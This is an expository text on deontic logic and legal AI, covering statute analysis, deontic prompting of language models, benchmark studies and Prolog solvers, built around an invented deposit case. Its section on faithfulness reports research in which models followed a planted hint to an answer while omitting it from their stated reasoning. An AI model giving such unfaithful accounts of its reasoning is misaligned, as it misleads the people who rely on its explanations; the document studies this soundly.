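How much of a real statute consists of duties, permissions and prohibitions? Sleimi, Sannier and colleagues (2020), in *An Automated Framework for the Extraction of Semantic Legal Metadata*, classified 200 randomly chosen statements from the traffic laws of Luxembourg:

| Type of statement | Number |
|---|---|
| Obligation | 120 |
| Permission | 36 |
| Penalty | 20 |
| Prohibition | 15 |
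| Definition | 9 |

Obligations, permissions and prohibitions make up 171 of the 200 statements, or about 86%. Traffic law is a favourable example because it consists largely of instructions to drivers and officials. A statute on companies or inheritance would probably contain far more definitions and powers. The modal verb is also a small part of most statements. Sleimi and colleagues marked 230 conditions, 111 references to other provisions and 22 exceptions in the same 200. Some duties have no modal verb, as in the French text's "the police officer notifies the driver", which obliges the officer to do so.

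Penalty provisions often leave the prohibition unstated. China's article on theft, for example, only sets the punishment, and readers infer that theft is forbidden. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining p as obligatory if failing to do p necessarily makes a person liable to a sanction. This definition fits criminal codes well, though someone still has to decide what counts as a sanction. A parking fee and a parking fine both make a driver pay, but only the fine implies that she should not have parked there.

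A definition doesn't require anyone to do anything. For example, "a tenancy ends when the tenant hands back the keys" fixes when the 30 days begin. The formalisation treats it as an ordinary rule without the operators O, P or F, and much of a legal argument may concern rules of this kind. The operators also can't settle whether a scratch on the floor counts as "damage", because that depends on what the word means.

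Powers are harder to express. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers cause confusion by trying to describe every legal relation in terms of rights and duties. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, proposed eight basic positions instead. As the table reproduced in *Hohfeld on Rights* sets out, they come in matching pairs, so that if one person has the first position, another has the second. All four pairs occur in the deposit case:

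| One person's position | The other person's position | In the deposit case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Duty | The tenant has a right to the 1,000, and the landlord has a duty to return it |
| Privilege | No-right | After a timely list, the landlord is free to keep the money, and the tenant has no right to it |
| Power | Liability | If there is damage, the landlord can end the tenant's right by sending a list, and she is exposed to that change |
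| Immunity | Disability | After day 30 the landlord can no longer end her right, and she is protected |

The first two rows concern what people must or may do, and O and P can express them fairly well if the formula also records who owes the duty to whom. The other two concern powers, which are abilities to change what people must or may do. In ordinary English, "may" can refer to either a permission or a power. On day 35 the landlord is permitted to send a list, because nothing forbids it, but he lacks the power to give it legal effect.

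Rule r2 deals with this indirectly, by making a timely list a condition of the permission to keep the money. That works for a power with a single, known effect, but many powers are wider. For example, one provision that Sleimi and colleagues classify as a permission, because it contains "may", lets municipalities restrict traffic on certain national roads. A municipality that uses it creates new prohibitions for every driver. To represent that, a logic needs rules whose conclusions are themselves rules. Logicians have built such systems, but they are considerably more complicated than the four lines of the deposit case. Counting such provisions as powers rather than permissions would lower the 86% figure.

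The basic operators also leave out who has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes logics that add an operator for "brings it about that", which can distinguish a tenant's duty not to cause damage from a duty to see to it that no damage occurs. If a guest breaks a window, the tenant has violated only the second duty. Without this operator, both duties tend to be written as O(no damage), and a program could not tell from that formula whether the tenant is responsible for what the guest did.

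### From a duty to a judgment

The derivation of the 2,000 starts from the court's finding that the landlord sent the list on day 35. If he disputes the date, the logic cannot settle it. It only derives what follows from the court's finding, whether or not that finding is true.

A court can dismiss a case on procedural grounds before it considers the duty, for example because the tenant sued too late, in the wrong court or against the wrong company. If there is a separate one-in-ten chance of such a dismissal, the 60% chance of winning in the earlier forecast falls to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, even though the landlord's duty to pay has not changed.

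Even if she wins, she may not get the money. The landlord may be bankrupt, or he may appeal, and she may prefer 1,000 now to 2,000 in two years.

A programmer could formalise some of this as well, because rules of procedure are mostly duties and powers of the court. A further rule might state that if the tenant proves a breach in time, the court must order the landlord to pay 2,000. But the conclusion would again have the form O p, which does not imply p. A judge who orders only 1,000 breaks that rule, but the tenant still gets only 1,000 unless she appeals successfully.

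## How is deontic logic put into a prompt, and does it help?

A deontic prompt asks a language model to state who must, may or must not do what before it decides the case. The model writes in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate the statute into formulas, but no program checks its steps. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether such prompts improve predictions of court decisions. Researchers have tested parts of the method separately, as well as other prompts that prescribe a way of reasoning. Those other prompts tend to make the written reasoning more complete, but they raise the share of correct outcomes only a little or not at all.

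### Four prompts for the deposit case

A plain prompt supplies the statute and the facts and asks what the landlord owes. A deontic prompt supplies the same text and adds instructions such as these:

> 1. List every norm in the statute. For each norm, state who bears it, whether it is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, which act it covers, when it applies and which exceptions defeat it.
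> 2. Compare each condition and exception with the facts. Quote the fact that decides it, or write "unknown".
> 3. List every breached obligation or prohibition.
> 4. State the consequence that the statute attaches to each breach, and then what the landlord owes.

A correct list of the norms has three rows:

| Norm | Bearer | Modality | Act | Condition | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landlord | Must | Return 1,000 by day 30 | The tenancy has ended | Norm 2 |
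| 2 | Landlord | May | Keep the deposit | The tenant caused damage, and the landlord sent an itemised list by day 30 | None |
| 3 | Landlord | Must | Pay 2,000 | The landlord broke norm 1 | None |

The tenancy has ended and the tenant caused damage, but the landlord sent the list on day 35, so norm 2 does not apply. The landlord therefore broke norm 1, and under norm 3 he owes 2,000.

The "Exception" entry for norm 1 serves the same purpose as the priority r2 > r1 in the formal version, and the model has to infer it from the words "may keep". If the model leaves the entry blank, it will still get the deposit case right, because the exception does not apply to a list sent on day 35. It would give the wrong answer only for a landlord who sent the list on time. A correct answer therefore does not show that the list of norms is correct, and a tester has to vary the facts to find the error.

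The instruction to write "unknown" deals with missing evidence. If nobody can prove when the landlord sent the list, a model with a plain prompt may assume a date and thereby decide who bears the burden of proof without saying so. A model that follows the deontic prompt should report that the date is unknown. The prompt does not settle whether the 2,000 replaces the 1,000 or is added to it, because the statute leaves that open.

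Two earlier prompts also prescribe the order of reasoning. One is the legal syllogism prompt from *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023). A syllogism derives a conclusion from a general statement (the major premise) and a particular one (the minor premise). The prompt explains that the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. It ends with "Let us use legal syllogism to think and output the judgment". Law students learn this pattern, although legal theorists dispute that judges strictly follow it, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out.

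The deposit case does not fit well into a single syllogism. A model could write that a landlord who breaks the duty must pay double, that this landlord broke it, and that he therefore owes 2,000. But the hard part is deciding whether he broke the duty. That depends on another rule and its exception, and the syllogism has no place for an exception.

The other prompt has three steps, called ask, discriminate and predict. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces it for Chinese criminal cases with several defendants or easily confused charges. The model first answers four questions: whether the defendant has a special status, such as being a public official; what he did and with what result; whose interests he harmed; and whether he acted intentionally or negligently. It then lists the most likely charges and compares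 each with those answers. Finally, it predicts the charge, the article and the sentence. In the deposit case, a model could take "keeps the money", "returns 1,000" and "pays 2,000" as candidates and look for the fact that separates them, which is the date of the list.

### How much the earlier prompts helped

Jiang and Yang tested their syllogism prompt on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with 800 cases from CAIL2018, 100 for each of eight common charges. In one case, a man kicked another to the ground during a quarrel and forced him to hand over his phone. GPT-3 answered "theft and assault" both to a plain prompt and when told to think step by step. With the syllogism prompt, it gave the correct charge, "robbery". The step-by-step prompt sometimes drew irrelevant facts into the charge. For a thief who had surrendered to the police, GPT-3 gave the charge as "theft and surrender". The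 syllogism prompt states the law first, which kept the model to the facts that the law made relevant.

The table shows the share of charges that each model predicted correctly. The GPT-3 column uses Jiang and Yang's 800 cases, and the other three use 1,120 cases that Deng and colleagues took from CAIL2018, so the GPT-3 figures can't be compared with the others. The Qwen2 models are from Alibaba, and the number after "Qwen2" in each name is the model's number of weights in billions.

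| Way of reasoning | GPT-3, prompt only | Qwen2 7B, prompt only | Qwen2 72B, prompt only | Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 41.7% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| Step by step | 58.8% | 45.7% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
| Legal syllogism | 68.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ask, discriminate, predict | Not tested | 45.0% | 58.4% | 77.9% |

The syllogism prompt beat a direct answer by four percentage points, or 32 of the 800 cases. On a slightly older version of GPT-3, a step-by-step prompt beat the syllogism prompt 49% to 40%, though that model's answers were too erratic to score reliably. The syllogism prompt did not include the statute, so GPT-3 had to produce the law from memory. In one robbery case it gave the right charge but cited Article 266 instead of Article 263.

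The ask, discriminate, predict prompt improved accuracy even less. Deng and colleagues included worked examples in it, and for the larger Qwen2 model, examples with no prescribed reasoning raised accuracy to 57.4%. The three steps added one percentage point to that, or about eleven cases. The smaller model did slightly better with ordinary step-by-step reasoning than with this prompt.

Fine-tuning on the three steps helped more. The 72B model received the correct charge and article for each case and wrote out the reasoning, and the 7B model learned from these texts. Its accuracy on charges was 3.8 points higher than after fine-tuning on answers alone. Most of the benefit came from confusable charges. On the quarter of charges where BERT did worst, macro-F1 was 16.7% higher in relative terms than after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.4% higher on the quarter where BERT did best. This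 suggests that a model has to practise a way of reasoning to gain much from it. But Kang and colleagues say that teaching a model the format isn't enough, so JPO adds rewards for the links between steps.

### The missing experiment

A controlled test of a deontic prompt would give the same model the same statute and facts and change only the instructions. It would need a control prompt that specifies an equally long answer, because length and step-by-step reasoning can change the results by themselves. It would also need cases that depend on exceptions and breaches, and decisions that cannot have been in the model's training data.

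In the closest published work, "deontic" describes the task, not the prompt. *DeonticBench* (2026) has models apply tax, immigration and airline baggage rules to facts. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) uses the hardest of those problems to compare putting the whole statute in the prompt with storing it in a file that the model searches with ordinary computer commands, reading a passage at a time. Searching raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 30% to 60%, but lowered a small Qwen3.5 model's from 34% to 11%. On predicting the outcomes of immigration appeals, each of the three strongest models did at least as well with one of the search programs as without. These results are relevant to deontic prompts because the first instruction is to list the norms, and a model cannot list a norm it has not found.

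*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2025) proposes a formal method for validating a predicted judgment by checking it against earlier cases written in a detailed deontic language. The method is not a prompt and does not produce the predictions.

### Listing the norms

*Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) examines the first step, extracting norms from a text. Early prompts often made ChatGPT name the right parties in the wrong roles. The direction of a norm depends on its type. A person who makes a commitment owes something to the other party, while a person under a prohibition is restrained by the other party. Results improved when the prompt spelled out these directions, but rewording it made little difference. If the roles were reversed in the deposit case, the tenant would be paying the landlord 2,000, so the "Bearer" column needs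 a precise definition.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, go further by having language models turn Australian legal norms into defeasible rules. Their system splits complicated sentences into small units, extracts a rule from each, and checks whether the rules are well formed and make sense. Even the invented statute needs splitting, because its second sentence contains a permission, two conditions and a deadline that refers back to the previous sentence. Neither project measures whether a better list of norms improves prediction.

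Models also rely too heavily on words such as "must". In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave several language models 445 everyday statements that impose no duty and 445 from a collection about moral duties. They asked whether each statement was deontic, with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday statements as deontic without these words and 98% with them. For the statements about duties, the figures were 6% and 99%, so it missed nearly all the real duties when no keyword marked them.

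The keywords also affect people's judgments, but less than they affect GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), human raters gave the everyday statements an average of 1.90 without the keywords and 3.33 with them, while GPT-4o gave 0.10 and 4.90.

The wording of the question may exaggerate the bias, because a linguist could reasonably call "you must carry an umbrella when it rains" a deontic sentence even though nobody has a legal or moral duty to carry one. But the bias persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was an obligation, or whether it required compliance in all cases.

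In a statute, "must" usually signals a duty, so relying on the word works most of the time. It fails for duties written without a modal verb, like the police officer's duty to notify the driver. It also fails for rules that use "must" without imposing a duty, like the rule that a will must have two witnesses, which sets a condition for a valid will. Asking models to reason was not enough to remove this bias toward the keyword, because they sometimes cited the keyword to justify their answer. Worked examples that explained each judgment reduced the bias. A deontic prompt should therefore probably include an example of each exception.

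Models tend to use fewer obligation words than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found 25.7 obligation words per 10,000 in short stories by people, 9.7 in stories by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 in stories by GPT-4o. Fiction is weak evidence about legal drafting, but the difference is a reason to make a model name the modality of each norm instead of summarising the statute freely.

### Reasoning from the norms

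Once a model has the right list, it has to draw the right conclusions from it. Ozeki and colleagues wrote 640 short problems in eleven patterns, such as whether "you are not required to attend" implies "you may stay away". They tested five models with three kinds of prompt. GPT-4o got 84% right with no examples, 97% with one solved example of each pattern, and 85% when it reasoned step by step. The researchers note that the solved examples may have shown the model how to match a pattern without improving its reasoning.

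GPT-4o often rejected the step from "must" to "may", but it accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording of some test items may partly explain this. In one, the model is supposed to conclude from a duty to look after one's health that a person "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o refused, explaining that "can choose" implies an option, and many English speakers would agree. The step from "must" to "may" matters when norms conflict. Suppose a court order forbids the landlord to make any payments while the statute requires him to return the deposit. If he must pay, he is also permitted to pay, which contradicts the order. A model that does not make this inference may list both norms without reporting the conflict.

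The same models were affected by whether the sentences agreed with common sense. GPT-4o scored 94% on sentences that did, 87% on sentences with made-up words and 72% on sentences that contradicted common sense, such as "it is not obligatory to care for your children". This is worrying for law, because a statute applies whether or not it seems sensible. A model that reasons well from a rule about returning deposits may reason badly from an odd rule in a tax code.

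Ozeki and colleagues also tested reasoning with two premises. GPT-4o did worst on arguments such as "First-year students must submit assignments; Mia is not a first-year student; therefore, Mia need not submit assignments." The conclusion does not follow, because another rule may require Mia to submit them. Lawyers sometimes argue this way when they believe a code lists every duty. A deontic prompt should therefore specify whether the statute it supplies lists every duty.

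All five models have since had successors, and newer models do much better on at least one related test. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. For example, the rule might be "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each of four cards describes one situation. One side shows whether blood was spilled, and the other shows whether the nurse wore gloves. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The solver has to choose the cards that could reveal a breach, which are "blood" and "no gloves".

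The researchers wrote 80 problems with duties or prohibitions and 80 with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. An answer counted only if the model chose exactly the two right cards. These are the scores without examples:

| Model | Duties and prohibitions | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
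| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 62.5% | 52.5% |

Unlike Llama 3.3, the first four models reason at length before they answer. All nine models in the study did better on duties than on arbitrary rules, as people do.

The weaker models tended to choose the cards named in the rule and to overlook "not", which can make them miss a breach. Llama 3.3 chose the card showing a breach every time the rule was a prohibition, but only 47.5% of the time when it was a duty to act. The card showing a breach of "must not wear gloves" is "gloves", a word in the rule, while for "must wear gloves" it is "no gloves". The landlord breached a duty to act, since he failed to return the money. The two largest reasoning models found every breach of either kind.

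The inferences that a deontic prompt requires are probably no longer the main obstacle for strong models, at least when they apply one rule at a time. But the puzzles contain no exceptions, no chains of norms and no doubt about whether a fact satisfies a condition. The selection task is also famous, so a model's training data may include many versions of it.

### Telling GPT-5.4 how the Court reasons

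Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested how far instructions about legal reasoning improve a recent model on real cases. They took judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. Its first paragraph grants the right, and its second allows a state to restrict it under certain conditions. In the terms of a deontic prompt, the state must not interfere unless an exception applies. The Court works through four steps:

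1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's expression?
2. Did the law provide for the interference?
3. Did the interference pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, which mainly means proportionate to the aim?

Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law as the judgment describes them, so the test measures categorisation rather than forecasting. They compared three prompts. The first gave no guidance on how to reason, the second contained the four steps as written by a legal expert, and the third had the model derive a strategy from the Court's own guide to Article 10 and then apply it.

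Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. Each prompt's accuracy is the share of 22 cases in which the model agreed with the Court:

| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| The expert's four steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Strategy derived from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
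| Always answering "violation" | Not applicable | 77% |

The expert's prompt produced the best reasoning, but it predicted the result no better than always answering "violation" would. The prompt without guidance got one more case right, which is no real difference. Wrong predictions averaged 4.20 for comprehensive reasoning, almost as high as the 4.27 for correct ones. With only 22 cases, though, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. Around half of the full 30 cases may have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which would make its accuracy more disappointing.

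Even without guidance, the model included 96% of the four steps. It had already learned the test in training, so the expert's prompt could only make it apply the test more reliably. It most often skipped the lawfulness step.

The students gave the proportionality step their lowest ratings. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to an inmate. The Court found the restriction proportionate because large bundles of loose paper can hide messages and the staff could not reasonably check them all. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but then went on to the next step, even though an unlawful interference would have ended the case with a violation. The model had relied on a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later overturned, and its input left out the arguments showing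 that the parties agreed on lawfulness.

Raina and colleagues found the same faults in other cases, along with a tendency to predict "violation", the more common result. A deontic prompt would at least require a definite answer on whether the exception applied, but it would not supply the Court's understanding of how prisons work.

### Stating the doctrine or supplying it

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked whether requiring a language model to reason in terms of legal doctrine constrains it. Doctrine here means the tests and principles a court has developed for applying a rule. Legal formalists hold that doctrine determines what judges decide, while many legal realists think judges decide for other reasons and use doctrine to justify the result. If these realists are right, giving a model the doctrine should make little difference to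 its predictions.

The study used 13 recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 protects. Each model read the short summary of facts that the Court's staff prepare before the decision, so the task was closer to forecasting than the GPT-5.4 test was. The study tested six models, one of them in two settings, and gave each six different amounts of help. One form of help described the Court's four stages of analysis and the questions that belong to each. The others retrieved material from the Court's guide to Article 11, either as passages similar to the case or through a map that links legal tests, questions and earlier decisions.

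| Help beyond the summary of facts | Correct outcomes | Quality of the answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| Description of the four stages | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| Material found through the map | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map material side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map material merged into an outline | 96% | 0.78 |

Describing the stages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or the quality of the answers. The effect varied between models, with DeepSeek-R1 gaining about two cases out of 13 and GPT-5 in its low-effort setting losing two. Retrieval helped much more on average, but the accuracy of GPT-5 in its high-effort setting fell from 85% to 54% when it received passages from the guide.

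The outline is the most relevant to a deontic prompt, because both organise the law before the model decides. GPT-5 wrote the outline in three stages: it set out the questions for the case, attached passages and precedents to each, and marked which questions were likely to be decisive. It was told not to answer them. The model under test then wrote the judgment. The gain from 90% to 96% suggests that organising the law helps once the model has the law.

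That conclusion is tentative because the test used only 13 cases, and running each one three times does not add new cases. The researchers chose two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, because their training data ended before the decisions. But GPT-5's training data ran until September 2024, so its outlines could have given the older models information about some of the decisions. The Court's guide dates from 2025 and might mention some of the 13 cases, so retrieval could also have revealed their results.

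The quality scores have problems too. Language models did the grading, and in Raina and colleagues' study, three such graders agreed with one another much more than with the law students. About a quarter of the points were for citing precedents well and making sources traceable, which retrieval makes easier. Engel and colleagues also report a composite score that shows a larger benefit from retrieval, but it exaggerates the gap. By their description, the composite for answers without retrieved material should equal their quality score, but the published figures are only three-quarters of it.

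In both experiments on the European Court, describing the structure of a legal test did not improve predictions by models that had learned that structure in training. A deontic prompt also supplies structure, so it probably has little effect on accuracy for well-known law. It may help more with an unfamiliar statute full of exceptions, where the model cannot rely on memory, but nobody has tested that.

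### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

With a deontic prompt, the model lists norms, facts and breaches that seem to lead to its answer, but it may have reached the answer in some other way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system made its decision.

In several experiments, models gave unfaithful explanations. They followed a hint about the answer that researchers had planted in the question, but did not mention it in their step-by-step reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews this work and notes that newer reasoning models also rarely reveal such hints. In the deposit case, the hint might be a clerk's note that the tenant usually wins in this court. A model could output 2,000 because of the note and still write out a perfect list of norms.

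Human judges also leave out reasons. In Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, the judges' decisions seemed to depend on sympathy for the defendant, but their written explanations avoided mentioning it. Three judges gave reasons to uphold the conviction and then voted to reverse it. Judges mentioned precedent in 61% of their explanations, compared with 63% for students and 99% for GPT-4o. They mentioned policy in 16%, compared with 63% for students, while GPT-4o never mentioned it. The judges also wrote the shortest explanations, averaging 93 words compared with 145 for GPT-4o, so they had less room to cover every consideration.

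The explanations did not reveal the influence of sympathy. The experimenters found it by changing the defendant's attitude while keeping the law the same. The same method works on a model. A tester can change the date of the landlord's list from day 35 to day 28 and check that the answer changes, then make the landlord rude and check that the answer stays the same. Kang and colleagues' fully trained model failed a test of this kind in 17% of cases. Passing such a test shows that the answer depends on the right facts, but not that it depends on the written steps.

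A more direct test is to change the deadline in the model's list of norms from 30 days to 40 and let the model continue from there. If it still answers 2,000, it did not use its own list. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) summarises research finding that models differ in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning, and that their explanations, like people's, tend to name only some of the causes of a decision.

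With some commercial models, part of the reasoning is not available. GPT-5.4 produced between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case on average, which OpenAI charged for but did not disclose. It can return a short summary, but the summary was empty in half of the cases with the unguided prompt. Raina and colleagues therefore graded only the final written assessment, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the internal reasoning.

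Grading explanations by machine doesn't solve the problem. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares language models with a legal expert in judging which passages of a European Court case support a predicted outcome. The models' agreement with the expert was fair at best, and this estimate is unreliable because it is based on 30 documents. The models disagreed with one another about the same document.

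A list of norms is useful even when nobody can tell whether it caused the answer. A clerk can compare each row with the statute and the file, and will notice if the model has listed "day 35" as the fact but written that the landlord met the deadline. That mistake is harder to find in a page of free prose. The clerk still has to trust the step from the list to the answer, unless a program calculates the 2,000 from the list.

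## Does it help to hand the logic to a solver?

A solver is a program that derives what follows from formal rules and facts, or checks whether they are consistent. In a solver-based system, a language model translates the facts of a case, and sometimes the statute, into code, and the solver works out the result. A clerk then no longer has to trust the model to get from a list of norms to the answer, as she does with a deontic prompt. But the model can still mistranslate the law or the facts, and the solver will then derive a wrong result. In published tests, solvers helped weak models a lot when experts had written the rules. The gains were small or inconsistent when the models were already strong or had to write the rules themselves.

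### The deposit case in Prolog

Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, suits this work because a Prolog program is a list of rules and facts. This one contains the invented statute and the facts of the deposit case:

```
may_keep :- damage(yes), list_sent(Day), Day =< 30.
must_return(D) :- tenancy_ended, deposit(D), \+ may_keep.
owes(X) :- must_return(D), returned_in_time(R), R < D, X is 2 * D.
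```

tenancy_ended.
deposit(1000).
returned_in_time(0).
damage(yes).
list_sent(35).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means that the program cannot derive what follows. Words that start with a capital letter, such as `Day`, stand for any value. So under the first rule, the landlord may keep the deposit if there was damage and he sent the list by day 30.

To find out what the landlord owes, a user types `owes(X)`, and Prolog works backwards. The landlord owes something only if he had a duty to return the deposit, and he had that duty only if Prolog cannot derive `may_keep`. It cannot, because 35 is more than 30. He therefore had the duty, and because he returned 0 of the 1,000, Prolog outputs `X = 2000`. If the user changes 35 to 28 and runs the query again, the result is `false`, which means Prolog cannot derive a debt.

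The program has no deontic operators. `must_return` is only a name, and Prolog would compute the same amount if the programmer had called it `rule_2`. The programmer has to add anything that a deontic logic would supply, such as a ban on contradictory duties.

### What the solver guarantees

If Prolog returns 2,000, that result follows from these eight lines. Prolog gives the same answer every time, which a language model may not, and a lawyer can compare each line with the statute and the case file. But Prolog does not check whether the lines translate the statute and the case file correctly.

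If a language model writes `Day < 30` instead of `Day =< 30`, the program still gives the right answer for a list sent on day 28 or day 35, but the wrong one for a list sent on day 30. The model may also encode the landlord's false claim as a fact by writing `list_sent(28)`. Prolog then correctly derives from that fact that he owes nothing.

If the programmer allows for a missing date, the symbol `\+` also puts the burden of proof on the landlord, as rule r1 did in the defeasible version.

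Some mistakes are easy to see. If the model writes `list_send(35)` in the facts and `list_sent` in the rule, most versions of Prolog stop with an error. This is less dangerous than a wrong answer because the user knows something has failed.

### Rules written by people

Researchers were translating statutes into Prolog long before language models could help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues argued that much statutory law is basically definitional. They chose an Act that defines who is a British citizen. Under one of its rules, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if the father or mother was a citizen or settled there. A definition like that is close to a Prolog rule and needs no operators for duties or permissions. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, profiled the program in *The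 British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) and described it as a proof of concept that covers parts of the Act.

According to *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, the team used APES, software that prompted the user for facts when the derivation needed them and could explain its answers. The Indian central government's pension rules were another application.

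In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a system of this type, covering the European Union directive on how police forces handle personal data. An official describes the situation in a form, and the program classifies the planned act as obligatory, forbidden, permitted or optional, or reports that it cannot decide. If no rule applies, it identifies the missing facts most likely to settle the question and asks for them. If two rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert, who may find a missing exception or a badly encoded rule.

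Writing the rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four to five pages a day. Someone must also encode the facts of each new case, which is impractical for thousands of judgments. Language models can do either job.

### Experts write the rules, a model finds the facts

Using a language model only to find the facts worked well for one narrow Chinese offence, causing a serious traffic accident. In *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legal experts reduced the statute and its official interpretations to 19 elements, such as the number of deaths, the driver's share of the blame and whether he fled. They also wrote the logical rules that lead from these elements to one of three sentencing ranges: under three years, three to seven years, or more than seven. For each case, the model only marks which elements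 are present.

The researchers tested ten models on 3,000 judgments. The table shows the share of cases in which three of them found the right range:

| Model | Facts only | Facts and legal texts in the prompt | Model finds elements, expert rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.4% | 38.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% |

The expert rules greatly improved the weaker models but barely helped DeepSeek-R1. The test was also easy, because 2,468 of the 3,000 sentences were under three years. Always predicting a sentence under three years would be right 82.3% of the time, more often than GPT-4o with the legal texts in its prompt. Seven of the ten models scored between 91% and 92.2% with the expert rules, so the remaining errors may come mostly from a shared source, such as the rules themselves or judges who departed from them.

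Few offences can be decided from a checklist of deaths and injuries. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) models a provision that depends much more on judgement. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets an insolvency practitioner, the administrator of a bankrupt estate, cancel a transaction that harmed the creditors. In the paper's example, a director sells the company car to himself a few months before the bankruptcy and sets the price off against a loan he claims to have made to the company. The transaction must have been voluntary and must have harmed the creditors, and the debtor must have known of the harm or ought to have known of it. If the other party gave something in return, this knowledge requirement applies to that party too.

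The researchers wrote these conditions in Catala, a programming language for legislation, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Terms such as "voluntary" have open texture, meaning that they have some clear cases and others where their application is unsettled. The program takes these terms as yes-or-no inputs rather than defining them, and a language model answers each one after reading passages from similar cases in a collection of 846 Dutch judgments. The model also extracts the dates.

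They tested the system on ten cases, most of them published in a law journal because they were legally interesting. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 or Mistral Medium 3.5 supplying the inputs, it reached the court's verdict in six or seven of the ten. Giving the models more past judgments did not help. F1 was 0.75 to 0.89 on whether the transaction was voluntary and whether it harmed creditors, but only 0.10 to 0.25 on the questions about knowledge. The verdicts can be more accurate than the inputs because a transaction stands if it fails any one condition, even if the model got another condition wrong.

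In one case, the program corrected one model error but could not correct another. Dutch law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy. Mistral's model invoked that presumption even though the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The program compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption, though the model's written explanation still contained the mistake. But all three models also found that the debtor's knowledge was unproven, so the program concluded that the transaction stood. The court had treated the knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it, which the models could hardly have inferred from the facts they received.

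In another case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same earlier judgment but reached opposite conclusions about whether the creditors had suffered harm, and GPT-5.5's conclusion matched the court's. A solver cannot determine which conclusion is right, because either one is a valid input.

### How well do models translate a statute?

Horner and colleagues tested the harder task of writing the rules. They split part of an Australian code on how telephone companies must handle complaints into 22 passages and compared the defeasible rules that models wrote with a version written by experts. The best models completely reproduced 36 of the experts' 52 rules, with the same conditions and conclusion. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules to do this, while a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 44 other passages from the same code wrote 45.

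No model in the main comparison mislabelled an obligation, permission or prohibition. The mistakes were elsewhere:

- **Conditions.** Models often gave a rule too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones.
- **Cross-references.** One passage allows a company to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote a condition for compliance with each clause, but none of their rules for those clauses could establish it. The permission could therefore never apply.
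- **Names.** The experts used one name, `resolvable15Days`, wherever the code refers to resolving a complaint within 15 days. Most models invented variants such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a solver treats as unrelated facts.

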